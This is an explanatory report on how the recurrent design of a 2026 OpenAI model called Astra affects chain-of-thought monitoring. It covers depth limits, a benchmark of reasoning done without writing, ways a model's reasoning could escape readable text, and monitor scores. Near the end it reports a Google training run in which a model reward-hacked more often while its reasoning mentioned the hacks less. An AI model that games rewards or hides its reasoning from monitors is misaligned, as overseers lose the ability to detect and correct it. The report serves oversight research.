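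How reassuring the ratio is depends on how much hidden depth is dangerous. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post written the day after the story, compares two answers. One is Fabien Roger's proposal that a model relies mainly on text if no chain of more than 100,000 operations bypasses readable words. Roger put GPT-3 at about 400 operations per token. If GPT-4 was as deep as GPT-3, Astra would use at most 800, less than 1 percent of Roger's limit.

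Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, thinks this threshold is far too generous. Experts he consulted on circuit complexity, the study of what a computation of limited depth can achieve, agreed that a limit on depth helps only if it is very low. Irving called a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound", and all four upper limits in the table are above 100. By this standard Pachocki's figure is little reassurance, but neither would the depth of many ordinary models be reassuring.

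### Greenblatt's questions

Before Pachocki replied, Greenblatt had said that Astra's reported design might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He welcomed the figure but pointed out that it would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could get better results by running Astra at much greater depth, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. He also asked whether Astra was unusually capable without written reasoning, and whether its design would make it natural to increase depth massively in later models.

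One reply to the general alarm was that a model's total depth matters more than how the model achieves it. By this argument, a 32-layer model that runs twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* accepts this, and its author suspects that the looped model would be slightly easier to monitor because reusing weights restricts what it can compute.

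That reply deals with Astra as it runs today, but Greenblatt was also asking about the ability to change the number of passes. To make an ordinary model deeper, a developer has to train a larger, slower one. A looped model can do most of its training with few passes and then run with more. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-weight research model from 2025, trained with an average of 32 passes and could use 64 effectively.

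Evidence also suggests that developers would gain little by adding more passes. Of two later looped models, Ouro uses four passes and Loopie uses two, and Nanbeige's developers also settled on two. All of these models are far smaller than Astra probably is, so the best number at its scale could be different. The post's author guesses that Astra makes three or four passes, based only on Pachocki's ratio. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how many passes Astra made in training, how many it makes now and how its test scores change with more, but it does not appear to have done so.

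Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that OpenAI had made looping normal and that other companies would take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to help set an industry standard, with technical specifications, for how monitorable models must be. A standard based on depth would need an absolute number, since companies can't compare their own models with one whose depth is unpublished.

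### An outside test of unwritten reasoning

One outsider tried to measure what Astra's depth lets it do. The test, LatentMathBench, gives a model starting values for a few variables and a long list of small calculations, such as b = b − d followed by d = a + 1. Each result can affect later ones. The model must reply with only the final value of one variable, so it has to keep track of the others without writing them down. A model's horizon is the number of steps at which it gets half the answers right.

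Astra's horizon was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and about seven times that of GPT-4. OpenAI offers no setting that turns off Astra's reasoning, so the benchmark used a prompt to suppress it and a check that each response had used no reasoning tokens.

The author said that the result proved nothing by itself, and later found a flaw. On some long but simple lists, Astra seemed to predict the final value from statistical patterns without working through every step. The author wrote two stricter versions. One only swaps values between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and a bit-by-bit comparison called XOR. The operations in the second version can produce any value, so they leave fewer patterns to exploit. Every model scored lower on these versions, but Astra still led the others by roughly a factor of three.

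The author could not find out whether Anthropic's models had made a similar jump, because Anthropic's system blocked the questions sent to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, with a message about its ban on reverse engineering and duplicating model outputs. It is therefore unclear whether Astra's lead comes from something particular to OpenAI's design or from progress that several companies had made by autumn 2026.

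A sevenfold gain looks surprising if Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. A rough estimate in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* makes it less so. It comes from earlier work on no-chain-of-thought time horizons, which measure the difficulty of what a model can do without written reasoning by how long the same task takes a person. In that work, 1.3 times as many layers doubled the horizon. If the same rule applied here, a model f times as deep would have a horizon longer by a factor of

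2^(log f / log 1.3)

For f = 2 this is 2^2.64, or about 6.2. A sevenfold gain would need about 2.1 times the depth.

This arithmetic is illustrative, not an estimate of Astra's depth. If doubling the horizon took 1.2 times the layers, twice the depth would lengthen the horizon about 14 times. If it took 1.5 times the layers, the gain would be only 3.3 times. The figure of 1.3 comes from open-weight models that differed in other ways too, and the post's author has little confidence in its precision and expects extra passes to help less than extra layers. LatentMathBench counts steps, not minutes of human work. OpenAI also had more than three years after GPT-4 to improve its training, which probably explains some of the gain. The benchmark therefore doesn't contradict Pachocki, but it suggests that "within a factor of two" can cover a large difference in what a model does silently.

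The benchmark's author also pointed out that Pachocki did not define depth precisely. A transformer keeps a cache of values from earlier tokens for later ones to use. In an ordinary transformer, each layer can use only the cached values from its own level, so the longest unwritten chain stays the same however much the model writes. Some looped designs save memory by letting several passes share a slot in the cache. With ten passes and five slots, the sixth pass overwrites what the first one stored. The next token's first pass then reads a result from the previous token's sixth pass, so the unwritten chain grows by about five passes with every token. After 100 tokens it could be about 500 passes long, although no single token went through more than ten.

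Nobody has shown that Astra shares its cache like this. If it does, one commenter thought, OpenAI's public statements "border on outright lies". That seems right if Pachocki meant depth over a whole answer, but a claim that depth per token is limited would be literally true of both designs.

### What OpenAI disclosed afterwards

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data as "diverse datasets" and explains in general terms that reinforcement learning teaches OpenAI's models to reason. The section doesn't give Astra's architecture, size or compute, or a reason for leaving them out. In a shorter launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't mention Astra's design either.

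OpenAI was much more open about its monitoring tests. In one group of tests, a second model reads Astra's reasoning and answers questions about what Astra did. OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of real cases it detects) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that detects 80 percent of real cases and clears 90 percent of innocent ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and less informative. Monitors that saw only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol.

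Outsiders can use the same method on other models. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets and the code for the measure in April. But outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's tests of Astra's reasoning, because the company still hides the raw text, as it did with o1.

AISI, which tested Astra for OpenAI, gave the best answer so far to Greenblatt's question about unwritten reasoning. On competition mathematics without a chain of thought, it measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra, 8.6 times Sol's 3.6 minutes. It warned that contamination might have inflated Astra's result. *Astra is hard to monitor* had expected general progress to raise the time horizon to between five and nine minutes, and its author suspects that something else had changed.

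Even this jump is compatible with Pachocki's ratio. By the rule of 1.3, it corresponds to about 2.3 times the depth. If Sol had half GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, Astra would be four times as deep as Sol, and both would satisfy the ratio. The ratio therefore allows too wide a range to show how much of the jump came from depth.

AISI's access was also limited, and it ran out of time to finish testing Astra as an agent. It made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. It also found that the ordinary API often omitted the summaries of Astra's reasoning, in up to 80 percent of cases on long simulated cyber tasks, so researchers without special access would often have lacked even those summaries.

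On the cause of the decline, OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. OpenAI measures this control by telling a model how to write its reasoning and checking whether it complies. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent. OpenAI's statement about architecture does not cover Astra's ability to reason without writing, although OpenAI found that this ability and the control had risen together.

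Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, who had since joined OpenAI, made a broader claim. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, he attributed the whole drop in monitorability to greater intelligence and ruled out architecture changes. Two months later, in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues reported that better pretraining and "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a chain of thought. That fits the system card's narrow denial but is harder to reconcile with Korbak's claim, unless Astra's own architectural changes were too small to matter. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing what the changes were.

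Kahn reported that Pachocki had promised more details of Astra's architecture. In the post itself, Pachocki seems to have promised only to explain why monitorability was declining, and did so soon afterwards in the essay *An Alien Mind*. The essay names three causes, none of which describes how OpenAI built Astra: models work in more complex settings, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining lets them do more without writing.

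OpenAI also promised in the system card not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI did not define the limit. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close Astra is to it or whether a later model has crossed it.

*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes two people at OpenAI who drew different lessons from the dispute. Joshua Achiam, who gave a personal view and would not confirm or deny the reporting, argued that publishing technical methods spreads frontier capabilities faster, so the public interest in any such disclosure should be "extraordinary". His argument is close to the safety argument for withholding GPT-4's details in 2023. Dean Ball complained that people were arguing over complex claims "with almost no ground-truth information" and wanted a law under which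 independent experts examine companies' designs and report to the government and the public. Ball's proposal would address Achiam's concern if the experts published their conclusions and kept the design private. It would help less with research that requires testing changes to the design.

### Measurements in place of methods

In the following months, AI companies published several new measurements of models whose designs they kept secret. On 22 November OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. If a model gives the correct next token a probability pᵢ at each of N positions, then

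loss = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ and perplexity = e^loss

A lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. At a probability of 0.8, the perplexity falls to 1.25.

As with GPT-4, OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, but outsiders can still compare periods using a series of results on the same text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the evaluator METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. More compute, better data or a new architecture could each make loss fall faster, and the loss figures don't show which of these were responsible.

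On 4 December Anthropic published its own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In it, co-founder Jared Kaplan warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The next day draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. draganover asks every leading developer to publish how perplexity relates to this ability in its own models and credits OpenAI with having done so, but still describes Astra as only "reportedly" a looped transformer.

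AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that same week that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. These figures help outsiders follow that trend, but they are less useful for finding its cause. An outsider could plot perplexity against unwritten reasoning for every published model and, if Astra did better at unwritten reasoning than its perplexity predicts, suspect its architecture. Testing that suspicion would require training similar models with and without the loop.

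Google had published something closer to such a test in October, in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. It had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning during a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while terms associated with it in the reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

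Google also reported a comparable run in which the penalty did not depend on the reasoning. The model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end of that run as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence in the other run. OpenAI had cited this danger as a reason for not training o1's thoughts to look acceptable, but outsiders could not test it on o1. Google described the mistake, the measurements and the comparison, so a university group could repeat the experiment on an open-weight reasoning model without knowing how Google built Gemini.
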